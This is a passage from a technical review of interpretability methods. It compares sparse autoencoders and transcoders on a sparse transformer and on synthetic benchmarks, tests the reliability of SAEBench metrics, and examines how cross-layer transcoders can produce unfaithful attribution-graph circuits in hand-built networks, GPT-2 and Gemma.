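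Korznikov and colleagues also looked for circuits behind 16 individual predictions. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model assigns "eat" a probability of 0.98. They ranked neurons by their effect on this probability and searched for a small set that would restore 95% of it when all other neurons were set to zero. Eleven neurons were enough. Some respond to the words "for", "something" and "to", others to a hungry character or a name, and those in later layers promote verbs such as "eat". Removing these 11 neurons from the full model cut the probability to a fifth, while removing 11 random ones barely changed it. The search found a sufficient set of at most 50 neurons for 15 of the 16 prompts, with a median of 12.

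These circuits are easy to read but may be unreliable. The search sets all the unselected neurons to zero at once, as Drori's pruning did, and the model normalises its residual stream, so the search has the same loophole. The circuits can also be incomplete. On the prompt "She brushed her hair and looked in the", three neurons restored 96% of the probability of "mirror", but removing them from the full model left 90% of it, so other neurons must also be able to produce that prediction. The main test of SAEs and transcoders doesn't depend on the circuits, because it uses only the keys and values.

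### Transcoders come closer than SAEs

Korznikov and colleagues ran this test on the MLP in the middle layer. The SAE received the MLP's output and had to reconstruct it. The transcoder received the MLP's input and had to predict the same output. Both had 8,192 features and allowed eight to be active, matching the real layer.

The transcoder's normalised error was 0.010 and the SAE's was 0.038. The transcoder's output vectors had an average best match (the MMCS score) of 0.709 with the true values, and its input vectors scored 0.564 against the true keys. The SAE's decoder scored 0.465 against the true values.

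The SAE's result is surprising because this layer satisfies the SAE's assumptions exactly. Every output is a sum of at most eight vectors from a fixed list of 8,192, with no negative weights, and an SAE could use those vectors as its decoder. The SAE's task also seems easier, since its input is the layer's output itself, while the transcoder must predict from a different vector which neurons will fire.

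Korznikov and colleagues explain the result by what each training objective rules out. An SAE can use any set of vectors that is convenient for rebuilding the outputs, whether or not the model computes with them. A transcoder also has to get the outputs right from the inputs, which excludes many of those sets. A layer with two neurons shows how this can happen. Let one neuron compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ and write along (1, 0), and let the other compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ and write along (0, 1). Suppose a tool has learned the wrong output vectors, (2, −1) and (−1, 2):

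| Input | True output | SAE's reconstruction | Transcoder's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | (3, 3) | 3·(2, −1) + 3·(−1, 2) = (3, 3) | 3·(2, −1) + 3·(−1, 2) = (3, 3) |
| (3, −3) | (3, 0) | 2·(2, −1) + 1·(−1, 2) = (3, 0) | 1·(2, −1) = (2, −1) |

The SAE can compute the right weights from the output on both rows. The transcoder has to give its first feature the activation $(2x_1+x_2)/3$ and its second $(x_1+2x_2)/3$ to be right whenever both neurons fire. These formulas fail on the second row, because $x_2$ is negative there and the real neuron would output zero. Training would therefore push the transcoder away from the wrong vectors. The SAE's only disadvantage is that it uses two features on the second row where one would do, which matters only if it needs the extra slot for something else.

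### Does the test favour transcoders?

One objection is that a transcoder with a TopK gate has the same form as the layer it imitates, so it could reach zero error by copying the MLP's weights. Korznikov and colleagues reply that the SAE's assumptions also hold exactly, and that the transcoder still does better when its gate differs from the model's. They tried other values of $K$ and two other gates. BatchTopK picks the largest activations across a whole batch, so some tokens get more than $K$ features and others fewer. A Matryoshka dictionary has nested parts, each of which must reconstruct the output on its own, so general features tend to come first. The table shows averages over three training runs.

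| Gate | Transcoder error | SAE error | Transcoder match with true values | SAE match with true values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, $K=8$ | 0.009 | 0.036 | 0.709 | 0.464 |
| TopK, $K=4$ | 0.024 | 0.068 | 0.661 | 0.378 |
| TopK, $K=16$ | 0.007 | 0.025 | 0.720 | 0.469 |
| BatchTopK, $K=8$ | 0.010 | 0.045 | 0.701 | 0.411 |
| Matryoshka, $K=8$ | 0.036 | 0.053 | 0.559 | 0.365 |

The transcoder's match is at least 1.5 times the SAE's in every row of the table. Korznikov and colleagues don't discuss whether the transcoder finds better features only because it reconstructs better, but the results in the table show that better reconstruction isn't the only reason. The Matryoshka transcoder has the same error as the ordinary TopK SAE, 0.036, but its match is 0.559 against 0.464.

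The reply is only partly convincing, because changing the gate alters only the threshold. Like the model's neurons, all these transcoders still detect a pattern in the input with one dot product, apply a threshold and write one vector.

The two tools are also less evenly matched than the reply suggests. The SAE's decoder can hold the true values, but its encoder has to identify the active ones from their dot products with the output, and 8,192 vectors in 256 dimensions overlap. If the values pointed in random directions and eight were active with strength 1, the inactive value with the largest dot product would appear to be active with a strength of about 0.7. A neuron active at 0.5 could then be left out of the top eight. A transcoder that has learned the true keys doesn't have this problem. Researchers could measure the effect by fixing the SAE's decoder at the true values, training only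 the encoder, and checking how much error remains.

Results from an ordinary network also suggest that the testbed's form exaggerates the reconstruction gap. *DifFRACT* (2026) compares SAEs and transcoders on the image-generation model FLUX.1, using the same architecture and training setup for both. At equal sparsity, the transcoders did about as well as the SAEs or modestly better, whereas the difference on the Sparse Transformer was nearly fourfold. Nobody knows the true features of FLUX.1, so the comparison doesn't show which tool recovered more of them.

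### Are neurons the right reference answer?

The scores above treat neurons as the correct features. This standard suits a transcoder, which is meant to describe how the layer computes, but suits an SAE less well. If two neurons nearly always fire together, a single feature for the pair may be a good description of what the layer represents, but it would lower the MMCS. Some of the neurons that Korznikov and colleagues examined by hand look more like fragments than whole concepts. One fires on the word "from" in phrases like "tired from playing", and another on the comma after a character speaks.

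The best outside support for using neurons comes from dense models. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that many features in 13 publicly available transcoders are close copies of single neurons, with a cosine similarity above 0.7 for both the input and output vectors. In late layers, these copies account for more than half of all feature activations. They recur across training runs and contribute most of the transcoders' faithfulness to the original model. So transcoders seem to find neurons even when the neurons were not forced to be sparse.

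In the same comparison, keeping only the most important neurons gave a more faithful replacement for the MLP, but transcoders were better at reconstruction and at picking out fine-grained concepts. Looking only at neurons would therefore miss some of what a dense layer represents. The Sparse Transformer probably has less of this hidden structure, but its labelling score of 0.866 doesn't rule out some.

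### Artificial activations

With artificial activations, the experimenter chooses the features, so there is no question about the right reference answer. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper with the same first author, used 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as features. Each artificial activation was a sum of about 20 of them, with varying strengths. The SAEs also had 3,200 features and aimed for 20 active ones, so their size and sparsity matched the data.

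In the simplest version, every feature was equally common. Three kinds of SAE, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and JumpReLU (which learns a separate threshold for each feature), explained about 67% of the variance in the activations but found almost none of the features. BatchTopK matched three of the 3,200 true directions with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth kind, TopK, recovered 99.9% of them. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on the number of active features for each input leaves less room for alternative solutions.

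Overlap between features can't be the whole reason for the TopK SAE's low match on the Sparse Transformer. The artificial activations also have 32 features per dimension, and they combine more features at once in fewer dimensions, yet TopK still found nearly every direction. The Sparse Transformer's neurons fire at different rates and in related groups, while the artificial features were equally common and independent.

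Unequal feature frequencies alone greatly reduce the number of features SAEs recover. In a second version, the most common features appeared in about 6% of activations and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four SAEs reached an explained variance of 0.71, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. An SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well after learning only the common features, because the most common 9% account for about 59% of all feature activations.

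### SAEs with random parts

The SAEs with frozen parts, whose labelling scores came up earlier, are from the same paper. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues trained them on real activations from Gemma-2-2B, an open language model from Google, so they had no known features to compare the results with. In the "soft-frozen" version, each decoder vector had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. If the usual tests measured feature learning, all of these SAEs should have scored much worse on them than an ordinary SAE.

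The table shows three measures other than labelling, for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active features. Probing measures how well the single most relevant feature predicts a property such as the sentiment of a text. Editing measures whether changing features can alter one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without altering others.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
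| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder, limit 0.8 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Soft-frozen decoder, limit 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues rely most on the soft-frozen SAE, which matches the trained one at editing. They calculate that its vectors have almost no chance of reaching a given true feature, and conclude that it succeeds through tiny adjustments to random directions. The calculation is right about exact matches, but a limit of 0.8 allows large adjustments. A vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to the starting one, because $0.8^2+0.6^2=1$. Even the 0.95 limit allows a similarity of 0.31. By comparison, the closest of 73,728 random vectors in this space would typically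 have a similarity of about 0.09 to a given feature. The soft-frozen SAE can therefore learn a good deal about the true features.

The fully frozen decoder is a cleaner control. With it, the editing score drops from 0.72 to 0.55, as hoped, but the probing score hardly changes. Probing depends only on when a feature is active and never uses the decoder vectors. The near tie therefore shows that probing can't be used to assess the decoder's quality, and it is little evidence about SAEs.

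Freezing parts of a TopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B also left its scores competitive, and they infer that TopK succeeded on artificial activations only because the setup was simple. That may be true, but by their own argument these scores can't tell us whether an SAE has learned the right features, so the scores can't show that TopK failed to learn them.

### A larger synthetic benchmark

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates artificial activations with more of the structure that real features probably have. The standard version has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Some features are active much more often than others. About two-thirds belong to trees, in which a feature can be active only when its parent is, and only one child of a parent can be active at a time. This imitates how a golden retriever is a kind of dog, which is a kind of animal.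 The features also have weak random correlations with one another.

They recommend SAEs with only 4,096 features because, they argue, SAEs for real language models always have fewer features than the true number. They use two scores. The first is the average cosine similarity after pairing each learned vector with a different true one, so two true features can't be matched to the same learned vector, as they can in MMCS. The second is the F1 score, which combines precision and recall to measure whether a learned feature is active on the right inputs.

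Matryoshka SAEs did best on both scores despite poor reconstruction, followed by BatchTopK and JumpReLU, which had similar scores. The highest F1 was about 0.88. Simple linear classifiers, trained on the true labels for the 4,096 most common features, averaged 0.974. The activations therefore contain enough information to detect these features with a linear readout, but the SAEs miss some of it. This may be partly because the SAEs are too small, since an SAE with too few features can lower its error by blending several true ones. But the SAEs in *Sanity Checks* and those trained on the Sparse Transformer were large enough to represent every feature and still missed many.

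Matching Pursuit SAEs were the most instructive failure. They pick the feature that best matches the activation, subtract its contribution, and repeat the process on what is left. They had the best reconstruction of all the SAEs but scored poorly on both measures of the features. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the same features into fewer dimensions, the other SAEs reconstructed activations less well. Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed them better, but their features got worse.

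A rough calculation shows that a good search can reconstruct over 90% of an activation from a dictionary of random vectors. Among 3,200 random vectors in 100 dimensions, the best match for a given activation has a cosine similarity of about 0.35, which accounts for about 12% of the activation. Repeating the search 20 times, each time on the remainder, would leave $0.88^{20}$, or about 8%. Packing more features into the same number of dimensions makes it easier to find a close match by chance. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* describes a related problem in SAEs trained with little computation. Their reconstruction can appear to have converged while dictionaries from different runs are hardly more alike than random ones.

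Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their benchmark a best case for SAEs because every feature really is a direction, but it may be harder than a real model in other ways. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, a later post about using an AI agent to improve SAEs on the benchmark, says that the benchmark's designers deliberately made it difficult. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows how strongly real features correlate or how deep their hierarchies go. An SAE design could therefore fail because the benchmark's settings are harsher than reality, although Decode Research, which hosts the benchmark's documentation, concludes that a design that fails there has little chance on a real model. When the post was written, its authors had not yet checked how well their improvements carried over to language models.

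### Testing the benchmarks themselves

Known features can also be used to check SAE benchmarks. Most researchers compare SAEs using SAEBench, a collection of tests on real language models that includes probing, labelling and editing. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) built versions of three of these tests for the artificial activations in *SynthSAEBench*. Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five kinds and added a perfect one, whose decoder holds the 4,096 most common true directions and whose encoder returns their exact activations. A good test should put the perfect SAE first and rank the others roughly by how well they match the true features.

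The first of the three, sparse probing, trains a classifier on the few SAE features most related to some property. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that has learned a false association, for example because every doctor in its training data was a man. It deletes the $N$ SAE features most associated with being a man and measures how much of the bias disappears. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) deletes the features that matter most for one category and checks that classifiers for similar categories still work. The table shows how each test's ranking of the 35 trained SAEs correlated with their true match, where 1 would be perfect agreement:

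| Test | Correlation with true match |
|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 16 features, property is one true feature | 0.49 |
| Sparse probing, 16 features, property combines several | 0.82 |
| TPP, 10 features deleted (the usual setting) | −0.03 |
| TPP, 500 features deleted | 0.60 |
| SCR, 10 features deleted (the usual setting) | 0.65 |
| SCR, 500 features deleted | −0.64 |

At SCR's usual setting, the perfect SAE scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones, though the metric otherwise looks acceptable. This is probably because a perfect dictionary stores the unwanted property in just one or two features, so deleting ten also removes several unrelated ones. An SAE that spreads the property over ten features would benefit from the same procedure. Sparse probing is more sensible but too easy. On single features, nearly all the trained SAEs were over 99% accurate, although their average match with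 the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

Results on Gemma-2-2B were similar. When 500 features were candidates for deletion, both SCR and TPP scores fell as the SAEs trained, which would imply that training makes an SAE worse. Chanin also shuffled the decoder vectors of a good SAE, so that every feature wrote in the wrong direction. The probing and labelling scores didn't change, because these tests don't use the decoder, while the editing score fell from 0.70 to 0.29. Chanin could not check labelling and editing against true features, because artificial activations have no text to label or model to edit.

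Chanin recommends dropping SCR and TPP, and found that the most reliable test was a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5, though even that version struggled to detect small differences. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso defend the realism of *SynthSAEBench* partly by noting that it ranks SAEs much as SAEBench does. That agreement is limited support because SAEBench is unreliable, although the probing results they cite are among the more reliable ones.

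### Where the testbeds agree

Tests on both the trained model and the artificial activations show that an SAE can reconstruct activations well without finding the right features. They also show that SAEs miss many features even when every activation is a sparse sum of fixed directions, so researchers can't attribute all SAE failures to real models representing features in some other way.

Reconstruction error can still indicate how well an SAE matches the known features. Among the three SAEs with $K=8$ on the Sparse Transformer, those with lower error also matched better. The same was true when Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues ran their four kinds of SAE on the activations from *SynthSAEBench*. Error is not a good guide when the SAEs differ in how thoroughly they search, as with Matching Pursuit, or in what else they optimise, as with Matryoshka.

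Tests have produced different rankings of SAEs. TopK came first and Matryoshka last on the Sparse Transformer. The order was the same when Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues used *SynthSAEBench*, where TopK's average match was 0.64 and Matryoshka's 0.31 with 20 active features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso ranked Matryoshka first on the same data, but they didn't include TopK. They also gave Matryoshka a modified training loss that revives dead features, and they scored the match differently. Given these differences, it isn't clear which ranking to believe, and a researcher choosing an SAE for a real model shouldn't rely heavily on either.

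Artificial activations can't help compare SAEs with transcoders, because they contain no computation for a transcoder to imitate. The evidence that transcoders recover known features better than SAEs therefore seems to rest on one layer of one small model trained on children's stories. That evidence also covers only individual features, and a transcoder could find the right features in every layer but still connect them wrongly.

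## Testing attribution graphs against hand-built networks

Transcoders recovered known features better than SAEs in the test by Korznikov and colleagues, but readers of an attribution graph also rely on the connections between features. Those connections belong to a replacement model, in which transcoders replace the MLPs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) discusses a graph in which a "Texas" feature becomes active before the answer "Austin". This finding is about the replacement model, and it holds for the original model only if the replacement is faithful.

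Researchers have set the weights of tiny networks by hand, trained transcoders on them and compared the transcoders with the networks to see how the connections in attribution graphs can go wrong. Olah did this with a single layer, and a later team used two layers.

### A feature that memorises one input

Olah's network computes the absolute value of each input coordinate with two ReLU neurons:

$$y_i=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

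In the training data, each coordinate is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learns almost exactly the network's two neurons per coordinate.

Olah then replaced a small share of the data (5% in the main example) with copies of a single input, $p=(1,1,1,0,\dots,0)$. The transcoder now learned an additional feature, which adds

$$p\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\,p\cdot x-b)$$

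to the output. Suppose $\lambda$ is 1 and $b$ is 2. On the repeated input, $p\cdot x$ is 3, so the feature has an activation of 1 and writes 1 to each of the first three coordinates, which is the right answer. If only one coordinate is nonzero, $p\cdot x$ is at most 1 and the feature stays inactive. The network itself has no neuron that reads three coordinates together and treats $p$ like any other input, so only the transcoder has memorised it.

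The transcoder gains from this because it needs only one active feature on $p$, instead of the three in the ordinary solution. Those three features also rotate slightly, so that they no longer activate on $p$. Olah varied how often $p$ appeared and how strongly training favoured sparsity, and found that the product of the two determined whether a memorising feature formed.

To detect such features, Olah measures how far a feature's output on $p$ extends in the direction of $p$, then subtracts the largest of the output's three coordinates. The output (1, 1, 1) extends 1.73 in that direction, so it scores 1.73 − 1 = 0.73. An ordinary feature that writes (1, 0, 0) extends 0.58, which gives 0.58 − 1 = −0.42, and Olah counts negative results as zero.

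Text from the web repeats many passages, such as legal notices, so transcoders for language models are probably trained under the same conditions. Language models also memorise passages, and a transcoder that reproduces this memorisation is correct. In a dense model, it is hard to tell whether the transcoder is doing this or has memorised the passage on its own.

### Comparing slopes as well as outputs

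The network and the transcoder give the same output for $p$ but respond differently to small changes in it. If the first coordinate drops to 0.9, the network outputs (0.9, 1, 1). The memorising feature's activation falls to 0.9, so if no other feature is active, the transcoder outputs (0.9, 0.9, 0.9).

The Jacobian, a matrix of slopes, records how much each output changes with each input. For the first three coordinates at $p$, the two Jacobians are

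$$J_{\text{MLP}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad J_{\text{transcoder}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Olah's proposed remedy, Jacobian matching, adds the sum of the squared differences between the two Jacobians to the training loss. Here it would add 6, one for each entry off the diagonal. Computing whole Jacobians for a large layer takes too much compute, so Olah instead penalises $\|J_{\text{MLP}}v-J_{\text{transcoder}}v\|^2$ for a random vector $v$. The average of this penalty is proportional to the full sum.

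Slopes are informative because the Jacobian of a ReLU layer is a sum with one term for each active neuron, built from that neuron's input and output weights. Two layers that differ only in the order or scaling of their neurons have different weights but the same Jacobian. In the absolute-value network, Jacobian matching removed the memorising feature, but the features for the three repeated coordinates stayed slightly rotated.

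Olah presents this as preliminary and points out two problems. A transcoder could satisfy the new penalty with features that have large weights and very negative biases. These contribute steep slopes while barely activating, so the sparsity penalty hardly affects them. Matching the Jacobian perfectly may also be undesirable in a model with superposition. If the model spreads one feature over ten neurons, the Jacobian has one large component for that feature and nine small ones for other things those neurons help to represent. A transcoder that matched all ten components would model the nine side effects as well as the feature.

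Researchers have also used slopes to measure faithfulness in real models, and the results for transcoders are discouraging. In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues found that larger transcoders matched the Jacobian of a language model's MLP less well than smaller ones. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports that, in the late layers of Google's Gemma 3 models, six transcoders scored 0.1 to 0.2 lower on Jacobian similarity than a selection of the model's own neurons.

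This is partly because each active transcoder feature can contribute only one component to the Jacobian. Lindsey and colleagues propose replacing features with small linear maps that switch on and off. One such map could copy all three coordinates of $p$ separately while counting as a single active part. At the same sparsity, these maps matched the MLP's Jacobian substantially better than transcoders did. However, what a map does is harder to interpret than when it is active. The researchers first looked for the pairs of SAE features that each map connected most strongly, but found the results difficult to interpret. Studying the maps within attribution graphs worked better.

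### A circuit with two steps

Olah also gives a reason why an ordinary transcoder's computation can't differ too much from the model's. Each transcoder has to reproduce the model's output at its own layer, using a single nonlinear step. Similarly, two sorting programs that had to hold the same values in memory after every step would probably be the same program.

Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) loosen this constraint. A CLT feature at one layer can write to the outputs of later layers, so one nonlinear step can replace several. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, built a network to find out whether this happens. It has two MLP layers and no attention, and it computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 or −1. Layer 0 has four neurons:

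$$e=\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1),\quad f=\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1),\quad g=\mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1),\quad h=\mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

If $a$ and $b$ differ, exactly one of $e$ and $f$ is 1, and otherwise both are 0. The other two neurons do the same for $c$ and $d$. Layer 1 has one neuron, which is active only if both pairs differ:

$$i=\mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

The table works through one input for which the expression is true and one for which it is false:

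| $a, b, c, d$ | $e$ | $f$ | $g$ | $h$ | $e+f+g+h-1$ | $i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, −1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 (true) |
| 1, −1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 (false) |

All nine values have separate directions in the residual stream, so there is no superposition to make the task harder.

Lange and colleagues used Anthropic's method to train a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, the CLT reconstructed the outputs of both layers perfectly without activating any features in layer 1. On average, about two features were active in layer 0.

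Only eight of the 32 features in layer 0 are ever active, and together they work as a lookup table. Four of them each activate on one of the four inputs for which the expression is true, and write the intermediate values and the final answer at once. The other four each activate on a case where one of the XORs is false, and set the corresponding intermediate values to zero. When the expression is false, two or three features are active, and their contributions to the final answer cancel.

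An attribution graph based on this CLT would connect the inputs directly to the answer and leave out the step from $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$ to $i$. Intervening on $e$ exposes the error. On the true input in the table, setting $e$ to 0 between the two layers changes $i$ to $\mathrm{ReLU}(1-1)=0$ in the real network. The same intervention would have no effect in the CLT, because a layer-0 feature has already set $i$ to 1.

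The usual measures of graph quality would not detect this. One of them, the replacement score, is the share of influence on the answer that passes only through features, not error terms. A CLT with perfect reconstruction has no error terms, so it would score 1. Ameisen and colleagues also count short paths as an advantage of CLTs. In their graphs for an analogy about capital cities, the average path from the prompt to the answer had 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders, the ordinary kind that write only to their own layer. But in the Boolean network, the CLT's account is wrong because its path is too short.

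Per-layer transcoders did better on the Boolean network. They also reconstructed everything perfectly, and their layer-1 features read only the four intermediate values and activated only when the expression was true. This result is encouraging, but the training objective didn't guarantee it. The original inputs are still in the residual stream at layer 1, so a transcoder there could have used four features such as

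$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\tfrac12(a-b+c-d)-1\big)$$

one for each true input. Each true input would activate one of them, so the sparsity penalty would be no higher than for the correct solution.

### Why the penalty favours skipping a step

Ameisen and colleagues train CLTs with the sparsity penalty

$$\lambda\sum_{\ell}\sum_i\tanh\!\big(c\,\|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\|\,a_i^{\ell}\big)$$

where $a_i^\ell$ is the activation of feature $i$ at layer $\ell$, and $W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}$ joins all its output vectors, one for each layer it writes to, into a single long vector. Joining them makes extra outputs cheap. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of $n$ layers, the joined vector has a length of only $\sqrt n$. The tanh function lowers the cost further, because it levels off at 1. With activations, $c$ and $\lambda$ all equal to 1, the costs are:

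| Layers written to | One feature for all layers, no tanh | One feature per layer, no tanh | One feature for all layers, with tanh | One feature per layer, with tanh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 2 | 0.89 | 1.52 |
| 16 | 4 | 16 | 1.00 | 12.19 |

A CLT with a TopK gate, which limits only the number of active features, makes the additional outputs completely free.

Because the penalty applies only to active features, a large table incurs no larger penalty than a small one, as long as the CLT has enough features to hold it. These shortcuts can be much larger than the networks they replace, since a shallow network often needs far more parts than a deep one to compute the same function. Extending the Boolean network to ten pairs would take 21 neurons in two layers, while a table with one feature for each true case would need 1,024 features. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that such tables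 may be impractical for the computations in real language models, which would force CLTs to represent intermediate steps.

Merging layers is sometimes correct, because several layers of a model may strengthen the same feature one after another. CLTs exist partly to show this as a single feature. To check whether merging is appropriate, Lange and colleagues suggest blocking what one layer passes to the next. The behaviour should survive if the layers merely add to the same feature, but fail if the later layer transforms an intermediate result.

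### GPT-2 and Gemma 2

If CLTs skip steps in real models, their early layers should have a disproportionate share of the active features. Lange and colleagues trained a CLT on GPT-2 small and found that layer 0 had many more active features than later layers, often over three times as many. They also trained per-layer transcoders with the same setup, including a loss summed over all layers, and found about the same number of active features in every layer. The imbalance therefore came from the CLT's design and not from differences in how hard the layers are to reconstruct.

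They then built attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B on a few dozen prompts, including memorised texts and random sentences from the internet. With per-layer transcoders, each layer contributed a similar amount to the model's top prediction. With a CLT, nearly all of the contribution came from features in layers 0 and 1. This comparison is weaker than the one on GPT-2 because different groups trained the two tools. A CLT would also shift credit to early layers if it correctly merged features that persist through the model, so the pattern doesn't prove that steps are missing.

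In a later paper, *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained CLTs on Qwen3-8B with an average of ten active features per layer, which the CLTs could divide unevenly among the model's 36 layers. The number of active features peaked at 14.4 in layer 16, near the middle, where reconstruction was hardest, so extreme concentration in the first layer is not a general property of CLTs. But layer 3 had 13.8 active features although it was easy to reconstruct, and the last layer had only 0.9. Zhuo and colleagues attribute both results to early features writing to later layers with little downside.

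The tools disagree most clearly about a memorised text. Gemma 2 can recite the MIT software licence, and after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" it predicts "sell". Lange and colleagues used per-layer transcoders and found two groups of features behind this prediction. One group promotes any form of the word "sell", while the other activates on lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more such verbs. According to this account, the model uses general knowledge of grammar, and memorisation adds a correction.

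The verb-list features also activated outside the licence, on 11 of 20 new prompts with lists of present-tense verbs but on none of 20 control prompts. Pushing the features in the negative direction changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling", and a similar intervention worked on a licence the researchers invented.

They found no counterpart to these features in the CLT's graph. The CLT's own "sell" feature connected mainly to features in layers 0 and 1 that either identified particular tokens or were always active. Someone reading this graph would conclude that the model simply looks up the memorised text.

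The two accounts lead to different expectations about an altered licence, but nobody knows which is correct. The interventions are good evidence that the verb-list direction affects Gemma's output, but weaker evidence that Gemma normally computes its answer through that direction, since pushing on a direction can change an output even if the model makes little use of it. Lange and colleagues accept that the model may use a lookup table, in which case the per-layer transcoders have added structure that the model doesn't have.

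### Does a skipped step matter?

One reader of this work objected that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it makes wrong predictions about new inputs, and suggested testing the Boolean network on values other than 1 and −1. Lange agreed that a faithful replacement should behave like the original on new data, but argued that matching outputs is not enough, because two programs can always give the same result while multiplying numbers by different methods.

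The learned CLT's outputs on such inputs have not been published, but the four features in the formula above show how it could fail. On the input (2, −2, 2, −2), the real network computes $e=g=3$ and $i=5$, while the four one-step features give $i=3$. The network and the features are both correct on all 16 ordinary inputs.

Lange's multiplication example is a harder case because the outputs never differ. But people also use circuits to predict what will happen when they change something inside a model, such as removing a feature they consider harmful. Two methods that always give the same answer can still respond differently when someone changes an intermediate value, as the Boolean network does when $e$ is set to 0. Skipped steps therefore matter even to a reader who cares only about predictions, if those include the effects of interventions.

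Another reader thought the Gemma example might show only that this CLT happened to miss one feature. Lange replied that the omission was not a one-off, because the sparsity penalty encourages such omissions, and that the team was working on more examples. The penalty does create that incentive, but one example can't show how often it causes CLTs to omit features when they are trained on language models.

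Ameisen and colleagues report more favourable evidence from their 18-layer model. When they removed one CLT feature and measured the effect on another, the influence the graph assigned to the pair had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect, so the graph's connections are far from arbitrary. But this test covers only features that the CLT has learned. If the CLT has missed a step in the model's computation, there is no feature to remove, so the omission doesn't directly lower the score.

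### A circuit that people had already found

No published study appears to have scored a complete attribution graph against a compiled or semi-synthetic model. The closest work is *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire. It uses prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which GPT-2 small should complete with a number above 11. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had worked out much of the mechanism by hand in 2023. In their account, neurons in several MLPs raise the scores of years after the starting year and lower those of earlier years.

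Goodfire trained a CLT with about 590,000 features, built a graph for the 1711 prompt and tested its most influential features with every possible starting year. Many of them clearly concerned the size of numbers, but they matched the known neurons only partly:

- The feature with the most influence on the answer "18" mainly promoted years above 60, almost regardless of the starting year. It would promote 62 even after 90.
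- Another feature affected the answer only if the starting year was 11, and promoted numbers close to 11.
- A third promoted even numbers after odd starting years. In ordinary text, it was active where an opposite was about to follow, as in "pros and cons".

Features that work for only one starting year look like entries in a lookup table, as one would expect from the Boolean experiment. But Goodfire chose the features using a single prompt, which could have favoured ones specific to 1711. Goodfire suggests that combining scores from many prompts might give a cleaner circuit. The comparison also covered only features at the last token and their direct effects on the answer. It did not test the connections between features, so it can't show whether the CLT skipped a step. The circuit that people found by hand may also be incomplete, so it is a less certain reference answer than a network with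 hand-set weights.

### Proposed fixes

Lange and colleagues think the most promising fix is a penalty that sums the lengths of a feature's output vectors, instead of joining the vectors and taking the length of the result. The penalty for writing to $n$ layers would then be about $n$ instead of $\sqrt n$. Hansen, who has trained CLTs for the Qwen 3 models, tried this and saw little change in how active features were spread across layers.

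The tanh function may be part of the reason. In the earlier two-layer example, adding the lengths inside the tanh raises the penalty for one shared feature from 0.89 to $\tanh(2)=0.96$, still well below the 1.52 for two separate features. Applying the tanh to each layer's length separately would make the two penalties equal, which would remove the shortcut's advantage but give the correct circuit no advantage either.

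Another option is to let each feature write only to the next few layers. Training would also take much less compute, since a limit of five layers would reduce the number of decoder matrices in an 80-layer model from 3,240 to about 400. The limit would prevent features from jumping across most of the model, but it would not have helped with the Boolean network, where the skipped step is in the next layer. Preventing that skip would require a limit of one layer, which turns the CLT into a set of per-layer transcoders.

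*Sparsely connected cross layer transcoders* describes a CLT in which each feature may depend on only a few earlier ones. Its training includes a term meant to keep it close to an ordinary CLT that reads the original model's activations. Early results on the small model Pythia-70m were ambiguous, and many features never activated. The sparse version's connections are easier to trace, but the ordinary CLT can still skip steps, so the sparse version could learn the same shortcuts.

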